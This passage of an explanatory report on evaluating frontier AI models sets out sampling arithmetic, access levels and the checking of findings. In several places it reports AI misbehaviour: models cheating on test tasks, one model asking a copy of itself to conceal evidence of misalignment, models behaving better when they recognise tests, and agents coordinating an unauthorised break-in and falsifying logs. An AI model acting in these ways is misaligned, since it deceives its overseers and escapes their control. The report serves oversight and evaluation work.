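How much those cases matter depends on what the model does in them. 2,500 cases would be a serious nuisance if the model invented results that users could check, but even one case would be unacceptable if it gave someone working instructions for a biological weapon. Ten days of testing could not rule out such a case, even if every run were clean.

Comparing two models takes even more runs. An evaluator needs about 19,000 tasks per model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 1 in 400 from a rate of 1 in 800 at the usual 5% significance level. Developers can test at this scale. OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. Few outside evaluators have that many realistic tasks or the time to run them.

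The table is also optimistic, because real test runs are seldom independent. Suppose the 300 runs are ten tasks repeated 30 times each, and a model's misbehaviour depends mainly on the task. The evaluator has then sampled only ten situations, and up to 26% of all situations could still trigger the behaviour. Malicious users increase the risk by searching for the rare prompt that works. As Charnock and colleagues point out, sampling a model's answers cannot efficiently cover the vast range of possible inputs.

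### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

More runs would not have solved the problem METR met in June 2026, when it tried to measure how capable GPT-5.6 Sol was.

METR had good access by the standards of such tests. OpenAI gave it API access to the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version of the model. METR could read the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI also provided a setup guide for its Codex harness and gave updated answers to a METR questionnaire about risk. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed METR's text before publication.

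METR ran Sol on its Time Horizon 1.1 suite, which has more than 100 software tasks that take a human between a few minutes and a day. It counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed. Sol cheated unusually often, but METR adds that the rate can also depend on the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks, so it isn't a fixed property of the model.

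Sol's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these runs.

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The standard rule understates a model's ability if the model could have solved a task honestly but took a shortcut. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do and produces a figure far above the range in which METR trusts the suite. Leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which are the most informative for a model this strong. Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos under the standard rule, as Transformer notes, but under the most generous rule it could do nearly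 seven weeks of human work.

METR had no usable figure of its own, so it relied on OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend. From these it concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research, and so fell short of the "Critical" level. This evidence is weaker than a successful test would have been, because the scores came from the company that wanted to release the model, and a trend line is least reliable when a model makes an unexpected jump, which is what evaluators most need to catch.

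METR concentrated on ability because it thinks that limited ability, more than alignment, keeps current models from causing a catastrophic loss of control. It did learn something about Sol's conduct, partly from incidents that OpenAI shared, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR was reassured about such misbehaviour because OpenAI monitored its internal use of the model extensively, told METR about the incidents, and avoided training against the chain of thought. Such training might have taught the model to hide its intentions.

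The problem extended beyond Sol. In the title of a capability update from November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR described it as a general one: models were quickly gaining the skills that AI research needs, and evaluators were finding those skills harder to measure.

### Whether "we could not measure it" is a ground for objecting

An evaluator that objected whenever a test failed to show that a model is safe would now oppose almost every leading model. The argument for objecting is that the developer wants to release the model and so should show that it is safe. But opposing all of these models would not help developers decide which to hold back, and they would soon stop listening to the evaluator.

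When a test fails to measure a model's capability, what the evaluator can conclude depends on why it failed. If the developer's server crashed, the failure is equally likely with a safe model and a dangerous one, so p, the probability that the model is dangerous, stays where it was before the test. If the model solved every task, the test couldn't find the limit of its ability, but p should rise because an extremely capable model is more likely to do that. If the model cheated, the evaluator still doesn't know how capable it is but has learned something about its conduct.

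Suppose the nonprofit put the chance that Heron was dangerous at 10% before testing it, and that a dangerous model is three times as likely as a safe one to exceed the test's scale. If Heron does so, the odds that it is dangerous rise from 1:9 to 3:9, and p becomes 25%. In the worked case, that is well above the 8% threshold for a published caveat and well below the 49% threshold for open dissent. The same result would justify dissent only if the nonprofit's initial estimate had been about 24% or higher.

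A failed measurement is usually a reason to warn the developer and publish a caveat. It justifies publicly opposing the release only when there is other evidence of danger. But an evaluator can dispute a claim about the model without opposing its release. If OpenAI had cited METR's time horizon as proof that Sol fell below the "Critical" level, METR would have had good reason to say publicly that the measurement didn't prove this.

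### Models that recognise tests

The arithmetic above assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would in ordinary use. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and some behave better when they do. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) put the rate of awareness at 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for some experimental models. Models also searched for files with names like "grader.py" during tests.

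Apollo and OpenAI measured how reasoning about being in a test affects the behaviour of OpenAI's o3. They edited the model's written reasoning and counted covert actions, in which it secretly broke its rules. Removing passages about being in a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) stresses that an evaluator who can only send requests and read answers can't run this experiment.

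Reading a model's chain of thought reveals only some of the cases in which it is aware of being tested. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs of this awareness 6.5% of the time, while the model mentioned it in writing only 0.8% of the time. When Anthropic suppressed those internal signals in that model and in Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

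A null result can be much weaker evidence if the model recognises tests and behaves better in them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of ordinary uses. If it never recognises a test, 300 runs have a 95% chance of showing the misbehaviour at least once. If it recognises nine runs in ten and behaves perfectly in those, the rate in testing drops to 0.1% and the chance drops to 26%. If it recognises every run, it never misbehaves in testing, so 300,000 runs reveal no more than 300.

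Apollo's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how hard a null result is to interpret. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models Apollo compared it with. Sol also mentioned being in a test far less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. It may have been worse at recognising tests, which would make the null result stronger evidence than usual, or it may have become better at not mentioning them, which would make the result very weak evidence. OpenAI's system card acknowledged the second possibility, according to Transformer.

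Developers can make tests harder for a model to recognise. OpenAI, for example, takes real conversations that users had with an earlier model and has the new model respond instead. It used a similar simulation for GPT-6 Astra, but said that evaluation awareness still limited what its alignment results could show. The UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks produced less favourable results for Astra than OpenAI's comparison with Sol did.

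Apollo wants evaluators without access to a model's internals to assume that test awareness is always present and always affects the results. This is sensible when a test finds no bad behaviour, but test awareness doesn't always lead to good behaviour. METR saw Sol reason a good deal about the test environment and cheat anyway, so bad behaviour in a test is still informative.

### Apollo's case against testing only the final checkpoint

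In September 2026, Apollo Research argued that longer tests with better tools, the usual answer to a weak test, aren't enough if evaluators see only the final checkpoint, and gave three reasons.

A short test can miss risks for three reasons. First, a misaligned model can be dangerous while it is still in use only inside the company, where it might set up copies of itself that nobody controls or poison the training of its successor. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, told Axios in July that external release is "no longer the important barrier for harm". Second, many risks depend on the company as much as on the model, for instance on whether the company monitors every use and how its staff respond to an alarm. Third, the model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which is known as evaluation awareness.

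The Hugging Face break-in supports the first two points. According to OpenAI's technical report, it happened during routine internal tests of hacking ability, with certain safeguards switched off. A research model that OpenAI used only internally did most of it, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. METR had published its evaluation of Sol only weeks before, but even a perfect measurement of Sol would have revealed nothing about the other model or the barriers meant to keep both off the internet. The agents had begun messaging each other through an internal software store in May, so an evaluator working inside OpenAI would at least have had a chance to notice.

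Testing earlier checkpoints may also reveal problems that tests of the final model miss. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a scheming model escapes detection only if it chooses well when to misbehave and researchers can't understand its reasoning well enough to predict its behavior in other situations. A model halfway through training may not yet meet both conditions. Apollo proposes giving evaluators access to intermediate checkpoints, the training data, or a log of what the developer changed whenever it saw something wrong. Evaluators could do this work during training, so it shouldn't delay the release.

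Apollo thinks scheming is probably easier to detect during training, but says it is very uncertain about this. Nobody has yet seen a fully fledged schemer arise in ordinary training, so nobody knows exactly what to look for. If a March checkpoint deceives its testers and a May checkpoint doesn't, training may have removed the deception or merely taught the model to conceal it. An evaluator who opposed the release because of the March result could easily raise a false alarm. With the developer's log, an evaluator could see whether the developer had fixed the cause or had repeatedly trained the model to produce nicer-looking reasoning.

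For these reasons, Apollo Research wants embedded evaluators to have the same access as a developer's employees. Its *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims a developer should be able to make before continuing: training did not reward the model for subverting its developer, strong tests suggest the model has no tendency to do so, it never tried to during internal use, and the developer would notice if it reasoned about trying. A test of the final checkpoint provides evidence mainly about the second claim.

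Working inside a company doesn't guarantee an evaluator enough access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes two early attempts. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. The evaluators could not query the research model or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

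More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations have since signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories want evaluators to have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, private conversations with staff, and protection from retaliation. For its pilot at OpenAI, Apollo Research secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which will help readers judge any null result it reports.

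### What each level of access allows an evaluator to claim

Two proposals sort evaluations by how much the evaluator can see. Charnock and colleagues define three access levels, AL1 to AL3, for tests of a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI assurance levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for audits that can cover a whole company. The last column below lists the strongest claim an evaluator could make at each level, inferred from what they can check.

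| Level | What the evaluator can see | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | The model's answers and minimal background information | The model can do at least this, and our prompts and tools found nothing worse in the time we had |
| AL2 | Parts of the model's internals, substantial information, and the results of retraining it on the evaluator's own data | Retraining and targeted attacks on the safeguards also drew out nothing worse |
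| AL3 | Full internals and comprehensive information | We also found no internal sign that the model was hiding an ability or recognising our tests |
| AAL-1 | A particular system, with heavy reliance on the company's information | This system has these properties, if what the company told us is true |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, including on risks across the company | The company's main safety practices match its description, as far as we could check |
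| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems and practices, with few assumptions | The company as a whole manages these risks as it claims |
| AAL-4 | Enough to test the company's honesty as well | The company has not deceived us about anything that would change the result |

Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The top two levels are not yet feasible. They also want audit findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, which can happen within days or weeks.

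Charnock and colleagues think AL1 might suit a minor update or a low-risk model, and AL3 a release decision that depends on the evaluation. METR could not see Sol's internals, so the depth of its access was AL1, though generous for that level because it included the railfree version and the raw reasoning. Deeper access has drawbacks for developers. For instance, an evaluator who can see the probabilities behind each word of an answer may be able to work out details of the model's design. Testing on the company's premises or through a restricted API reduces this risk. Longer access also leaves more time for the model to change before release.

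Limited access makes it much harder to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability than to show that it has one. With only AL1, the nonprofit saw Heron break into the water company three times. The nonprofit would have needed at least AL2 and much more than eight days to say with any confidence that Heron could not do it.

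## Checking that a dangerous finding is real

The nonprofit's scoring software recorded three break-ins by Heron, but the nonprofit still has to check whether Heron really did what the scores indicate. Most possible errors have ordinary causes, such as a bug in the scoring, a password left in the simulation by mistake, or luck.

### The checks, in order

The nonprofit should do the quick checks first, because they can settle the matter in an afternoon. It should begin by reading the transcripts, the full records of what the model did in each run, along with the model's written reasoning if the developer shares it. This rules out runs that the software marked as successes although the model never did the task. METR's first estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon was roughly 13 hours. According to OpenAI, it fell to about 6 hours after people reviewed the runs and stopped counting those in which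 the model had exploited a shortcut. When there are too many runs to read, an AI reviewer can make the first pass. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) credits such a review with detecting many cases of cheating by GPT-5. The nonprofit has only three runs to explain, so somebody should read all three in full.

The test itself may also be faulty. OpenAI describes a case in which Irregular, a security firm that tests its models, meant to run hacking exercises without internet access, but a configuration mistake let the models reach the public internet. An evaluator who missed such a mistake could credit a model with solving a puzzle when it had looked up the answer. Evaluators can look for faults by trying to pass the test without any skill. A script that does nothing, or tries only the default passwords, should score zero. Someone who didn't build the simulation should also go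 through it by hand, because its builders tend to overlook the same things twice.

The nonprofit can then repeat the test with new seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. This checks whether the result was luck and gives a better estimate of how often the model succeeds. Three successes in twenty runs are consistent with a true rate from 3% to 38%. Thirty successes in 200 runs would narrow that range to between 10% and 21%. Twenty failures in a second batch wouldn't refute the finding, because a model that succeeds 3% of the time has a 54% chance of failing twenty times in a row.

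An evaluator can rule out a result that depends on one phrase or one situation by repeating the test with new wordings and new tasks. In 2026, AISI compared two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models, and some agents acted outside the limits of their task. DataCentreNews UK reports 19 such actions in 10 runs, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5, and says the institute traced the incident to a single challenge. The actions were real, and some affected real people. But 10 in 122 isn't these models' general rate of misbehavior, because a different mix of challenges would have produced a different rate.

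A good control is an older model, particularly one that people have used for months without the feared harm. If the older model also breaks into the simulated water company, then either the simulation is too easy or the ability isn't new. If it fails, that is weaker evidence of a new ability than the nonprofit might think. For example, the older model might succeed in none of twenty attempts and Heron in three of twenty. If the two models were equally able, all three successes would still be Heron's about 12% of the time.

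Then the nonprofit should test the checkpoint that the developer means to release, in case later training has removed the ability or strengthened it. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that one checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed an AISI network attack in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer one in 6 of 10. The newer one also solved an industrial control simulation that no earlier model had solved, so it probably was better. The change from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of that by itself, because two equally able checkpoints would show a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. The nonprofit should also test the release version with its safeguards on, to learn what a customer could get it to do.

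A second team can catch mistakes that the first team makes every time, such as using a misleading prompt or too loose a definition of a break-in. The second team should build its own version of the test and preferably not see the first team's conclusions until it has finished. This is often hard to arrange because evaluators work under confidentiality agreements, and the nonprofit may need the developer's permission to show its logs to anyone else. If the nonprofit can't get permission, the next best option is to use two of its own staff who had no part in the original test.

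Last, the nonprofit should ask the developer for another explanation of the finding. The developer knows things that no outsider can see, such as whether the training data included the software that the simulated company runs. In METR's test of GPT-5, OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. But the developer also wants to release its model, so the most useful answer is one that the nonprofit can test. If the developer says that Heron had memorised the simulation's software, the nonprofit can rerun the test with different software. An explanation that nobody can test shouldn't change the estimate much.

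### How far a positive result should move the estimate

Suppose 2% of models like Heron can break into a water company. The nonprofit's test flags 80% of the models that have this ability and 5% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 such models, 20 have the ability, and the test flags 16 of them. It also wrongly flags 49 of the 980 that lack it. So only 16 of the 65 flagged models, about 25%, have the ability.

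A positive result is 16 times as likely from a model with the ability as from one without it (80% against 5%), so it multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 16. Those odds start at 2 to 98, and one positive result raises them to 32 to 98. A second positive from an independent test raises them to 512 to 98, a probability of about 84%.

| What the nonprofit has seen | Probability that Heron has the ability |
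|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2% |
| One positive | 25% |
| One positive, then an independent negative | 6% |
| One positive, then a positive from a rerun with the same likely flaw | About 25% |
| Two independent positives | 84% |

In the worked case, the threshold was about 8% for a published caveat and 49% for open dissent. If release would certainly do serious harm once Heron had this ability, one positive result would be enough for the caveat and two for dissent. Whether release would do that harm is a separate judgement.

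A rerun adds little if it repeats the first test's flaw. Suppose the test has a 5% false positive rate, with four points from faults that would recur every time, like an exposed password, and one from chance. A model that lacks the ability but has tested positive once then has about an 80% chance of testing positive again. A model with the ability has the same chance, so a second positive leaves the estimated probability that the model has the ability at about 25%. Even if a capable model were certain to succeed again, the estimate would rise only to 29%. Running the same script a hundred times has the same weakness, because it precisely measures the model's success rate on a test that may be broken.

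The 5% false-positive rate is an estimate. Even if the test had correctly cleared twenty models known to lack the ability, the true rate could be as high as 14%, and one positive would then raise the probability that the model has the ability only to about 10%. The starting figure matters just as much. After a single positive, an evaluator who began at 10% would reach 64%, while one who began at 0.2% would reach only 3%. Two evaluators may therefore disagree about the same result because they started from different figures, which is easier to see if they write those figures down before the test.

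### Searching widely and looking repeatedly

Evaluators rarely run only one check. They try biology, hacking, deception and self-copying, with several tasks for each, and the more they try, the more likely it becomes that something will look alarming by accident. If a harmless model has a 5% chance of failing each of 20 independent checks, the chance that it fails at least one is

1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

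Four evaluators who each ran twenty such checks would have a 98% chance of at least one false positive between them. The public might hear only from the evaluator that found something.

Suppose again that 2% of models are dangerous, and that the danger would show up in only one of the twenty checks. At least one positive result then raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 2% to just 3%, because most harmless models would also produce one. An evaluator can avoid this problem by naming its main test in advance or by dividing the permitted false positive rate among the checks. With a limit of 0.25% for each of the twenty, the chance of any false positive returns to about 5%, but the evaluator will miss more real dangers. For software tests, it is usually better to treat the first positive as a lead and repeat that check on new tasks. The evaluator has chosen the check before the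 repeat, so the ordinary 5% rate applies.

An evaluator who checks the results after each run and stops as soon as they look striking is also more likely to report a false finding. Doctors and statisticians who monitor drug trials have dealt with this problem for decades. A monitoring committee examines the results while patients are still receiving the treatment, and it can recommend stopping early if the drug is clearly helping or harming them. If the committee applied the usual 5% standard at each of five looks, a useless drug would have about a 14% chance of passing at least once.

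Trial statisticians therefore set a stricter limit for the early looks. Under the Haybittle–Peto rule, a trial stops early only if a useless drug would produce a result at least as extreme less than once in 1,000 times. The final analysis can then use almost the full 5% limit. The O'Brien–Fleming rule starts extremely strict and relaxes as data accumulate. For five equally spaced looks, its limits are roughly 0.0005%, 0.1%, 0.8%, 2.3% and 4.1%. The Haybittle–Peto rule is easier to use because nobody has to fix the number of looks in advance.

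Suppose that models without any real hacking ability get into the simulated water company by luck in 5% of runs, and that Heron succeeds in two of its first five. The chance of at least two successes by luck is 2.3%, which is below the usual 5% threshold for significance but far above one in 1,000. After all twenty runs Heron has three successes, and the chance of at least that many by luck is 7.5%. A nonprofit that stopped after five runs would have announced a finding that the full twenty runs did not support.

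Committees that monitor clinical trials often accept weaker evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit, because waiting can harm the patients. Evaluators can similarly tell the developer about an early sign of danger on weaker evidence than they would need to announce it publicly. They can also gather more evidence more easily than trial committees can, because another twenty runs of a simulation take a few days and put no patients at risk.

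### The Zero Energy test

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published a finding that had already passed most of these checks. Its researchers had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulation of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a test of whether a model could independently find and use a way into a well-designed company network. Unlike many earlier simulations, Zero Energy had no weak point planted for the model to find.

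*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol, which EconoTimes calls the control model, failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the people who built the test had expected the simulation to hold for much longer, so they seem unlikely to have designed it to produce an alarm.

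Twelve successes in twelve runs don't prove that the model always succeeds. By the same arithmetic as for null results, the lowest true success rate consistent with them at 95% confidence is

0.05^(1/12) ≈ 78%

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven completed runs, which puts the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on its success rate at 76%. Counting the interrupted run as a failure would lower that bound to 66%, so evaluators should report how many runs didn't finish and why.

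These percentages apply only to further runs on the same network in the same conditions, because all twelve runs used that one network. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists many ways in which it differed from a real company's network. It was small, with no cloud services and no real users. Automated protection was running, but no security staff were watching for intruders or responding to them. AISI had turned off one of Windows' own protections because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The models also had a single narrow goal. Other omissions may have made the models seem less dangerous than they are. A larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide might have made them more effective, and AISI didn't measure how much they could help a human attacker.

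AISI also disclosed that an error in the network's set-up gave the models a better starting position than it had intended, letting them reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Sol attacked the same network and made no progress, so the error didn't make the test trivial. Chance is also a poor explanation for the difference. Even if Sol had made only three attempts, the probability that chance alone would give Sol all three failures and GPT-6.2 Astra none would be one in 455. But Sol's failure doesn't rule out that the Astra models needed both their greater skill and the easier start. Only a rerun on a corrected network could show whether they did.

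AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards and that the results don't reflect public use. The GPT-6.2 Astra checkpoint was close to the released one. Constantin dates the tests of this pre-release version to 10–13 November, about a week before the launch. AISI thought the results supported OpenAI's conclusion that both models had reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its safety framework. The developer and the outside evaluator therefore agreed about the finding, which removes one of the most common reasons to doubt an alarm.

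Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives partial support. It concluded that attackers using the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but its tests produced no successful attack on a fully hardened target. AISI describes Zero Energy as hardened, but the two teams attacked different targets and may not mean the same thing by the word. AISI's set-up error might also explain some of the difference. The safest reading is that GPT-6 Astra was much better at hacking than its predecessor, but that it remained unsettled whether the model could defeat the best-defended networks.

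Irregular's scores also show the value of a hard test. In its basic network attack exercises, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 100% of the time and Sol 94%, so an evaluator with only those results would have judged the models nearly equal. On the harder Zero Energy test, one model succeeded in every completed run and the other in none.

### Events that nobody can repeat

Some of the most worrying evidence comes from events that happen only once, such as the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. Nobody could rerun that week with new random seeds, and OpenAI had deactivated the research model chiefly responsible. When an event can't be repeated, an investigator has to compare different records of it and ask what else could have produced them.

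Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report what they learned during METR and Redwood Research's six days at OpenAI. Their main sources were more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted to a shared message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. They concluded from these that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed more interested in how the test would score them than in its answers.

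The transcripts were not fully reliable, so it helped to have both the agents' written reasoning and a log of their actions. Some agents had looked for ways to falsify the log because they expected the scoring software to read it. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained some false entries, all on a small scale. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents had shown little interest in altering their written reasoning, so an investigator could often compare what an agent had planned with what the log showed it doing. When an evaluator reads transcripts to check its own test and the model can write to the log, someone needs to keep a second copy that the model can't reach.

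The investigators couldn't read everything, so they sampled. In one random sample of 30 agents, nine (30%) had received work that traced back to a single agent coordinating the others. With so few agents sampled, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%. This sample is enough to show that the coordination was widespread, but not to determine how much of the activity depended on that one agent.

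The AI agents that did most of the reading ran mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. According to a footnote quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, an AI analyst described one agent's deception without making clear that it was malicious. The investigators asked a second AI analyst to review the case, and it suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the problem. They found no evidence that either analyst had deliberately understated it. But related models may share a blind spot, so their agreement adds little evidence. A person reading the original transcript, or a model from another company, would have provided a more independent check.

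More time also let the investigators correct mistakes. OpenAI had first planned a two-day visit, then invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. Until the third visit, they thought a word that kept appearing in the messages referred to a stage of the agents' project, when it was actually an agent's name. Nobody had lied to them, and more runs of an AI analyst would probably have repeated the error.

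OpenAI gave the investigators seven questions and set the dates their inquiry could cover. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives those dates as 7 to 13 July, while the investigators say the permitted period began on 26 June but almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later. They did not examine the agents' earlier incidents or the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. They also had not seen OpenAI's account before publication and did not try to confirm its claims. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings.

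OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' text. It allowed thirty quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, where the private report had contained over 100. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they say so. They also admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their editing decisions. Critics on LessWrong objected that such a report shouldn't be called independent, and that the investigators couldn't run experiments to find out what had caused the behaviour. One reader replied that OpenAI had at least let them return for more data.

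The critics are right about causes, but the narrow scope doesn't undermine the central finding. The messages and transcripts are good evidence that hundreds of agents cooperated in an attack outside their task. The attack happened even though a faulty test helps explain why they attacked: many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they went looking for ways to cheat. A single well-documented event is enough to show that such an attack can happen. To learn how often it would happen again, or whether a repaired test would prevent it, investigators would need access to the model to run experiments.

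METR has since urged AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to investigate the most serious ones in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR would ideally have independent researchers lead this work. Good records matter more for one-off events than for tests, because evaluators can usually rerun a test to collect data they forgot to save.

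### What a report must include for others to check it

Even if an evaluator does every check, readers may be unable to judge the finding from its report. STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in 2025 after consulting 23 experts, sets out what a report on a test for dangerous abilities should contain. They wrote it for chemical and biological tests, but its six headings suit a hacking test just as well. The nonprofit could fill them in for Heron as follows.

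| STREAM heading | What the Heron report should state |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The attack that the test represents, and the result that would count as alarming, fixed in advance |
| Test construction and scoring | How the simulation works, what counts as a break-in, who checked the scoring and what faults they found |
| Elicitation | The exact checkpoint, the safeguards that were off, and the tools, prompts and time the model had |
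| Model performance | Three successes in twenty runs, the range of 3% to 38%, and any runs that crashed or that the nonprofit excluded |
| Baseline performance | How an older model and a skilled person did on the same simulation |
| Interpretation | What the nonprofit concludes, what would have changed its mind, and where its staff disagreed |

When the model works as an agent, OpenAI also asks for the spending limit, the number of attempts, how the evaluator looked for cheating, and how confirmed cases changed the score. Where a test allows repeated attempts, it recommends giving the expected cost of each success, because a low success rate may not protect anyone if attempts are cheap. At three successes in twenty, an attacker would need about 6.7 attempts on average, so if each attempt cost $200, a break-in would cost about $1,300.

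The nonprofit should also list every check it ran, including those that found nothing. Otherwise, a reader who sees one positive result can't tell whether the nonprofit ran one check or twenty.

Some details that would help reviewers would also help attackers, so the nonprofit shouldn't publish a working method for breaking into a water company. It can leave the method out, say that it has done so, and give the full logs to a second team that both the developer and the nonprofit trust. The nonprofit can then name that team in its public report and say whether the team got the same result.

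## Judging severity when the threat model is uncertain

Even when the nonprofit is sure that Heron can break into its simulated water company, it doesn't yet know p, the probability that the release would do serious harm. That probability also depends on who can use the model, what they would do with it, and what a break-in would lead to.

### From a finding to a harm

The nonprofit can split its threat model into links and guess how likely each one is, assuming the earlier ones hold. The numbers below are invented and cover the first year after release.

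| Link | Question about Heron | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Can it break into a real water company as well as a simulated one? | 0.9 |
| Access and safeguards | Could a would-be attacker get hold of Heron and get past its safeguards? | 0.5 |
| Use | Would anyone in that position try? | 0.2 |
| Harm | Would the attack do serious harm, such as leaving a city without safe water for days? | 0.1 |

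The chance that all four hold is

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.9%

In the worked case, that is enough for a private warning but well short of the 8% needed for a published caveat.

The nonprofit's tests mostly measure ability, as does the UK AI Security Institute's Zero Energy test, which the Astra models passed with their safeguards off. The nonprofit needs other sources of evidence for the other links.

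What a model will do can depend almost entirely on the user's access. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that under ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept attack on a software flaw, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that a model's risk also varies greatly depending on whether the user is a novice, an expert or a state. Heron may supply the only skill an expert lacks, but a novice would still lack several others.

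Safeguards can look stronger in a single test than they are against a persistent attacker. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refused 91.5% of a set of hacking requests designed to get around its refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who made twenty attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI has filters and monitors behind the refusals, so the real figure for Astra should be lower. But the nonprofit needs to estimate how often a persistent attacker would get through, and it can't do that from a refusal rate alone.

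Heron might also attack without being asked. The use link then becomes the chance that the model acts on its own, and the safeguards link becomes the chance that monitoring fails to stop it. OpenAI's plans for Astra covered both kinds of attack. When OpenAI planted decoy targets around a very hard hacking test, Sol went after them in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

### What the release adds

Some of this harm could happen even if the developer never released Heron. If attackers using existing models already have a 0.6% chance of doing the same damage this year, and Heron would raise that to 0.9%, the release adds 0.3 percentage points. The nonprofit should correct for this either here or in H, the harm averted, but not in both.

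*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) makes this kind of estimate for one narrow threat, a lone attacker or very small group that engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. Righetti supposes that a test showed AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that AI could also help attackers draw up a workable plan. Righetti estimates that the number of people able to engineer such a virus would then rise from about 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly chance of such an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%, if nobody added new safeguards. The risk grows by a smaller factor than the number of capable people, partly because Righetti thinks the newly capable are less likely to try than biologists with doctorates.

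The added risk is less than one percentage point a year, but it comes to about 12,000 extra expected deaths a year.

### How multiplying guesses can mislead

Heron might also help people attack hospitals, ports and power stations. If there were ten such routes, each with a 0.9% chance of serious harm and each independent of the others, the chance of serious harm from at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.009)^10 ≈ 8.6%

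That is just above the threshold for a published caveat. An evaluator who studied only the water company would have understated the total risk almost tenfold.

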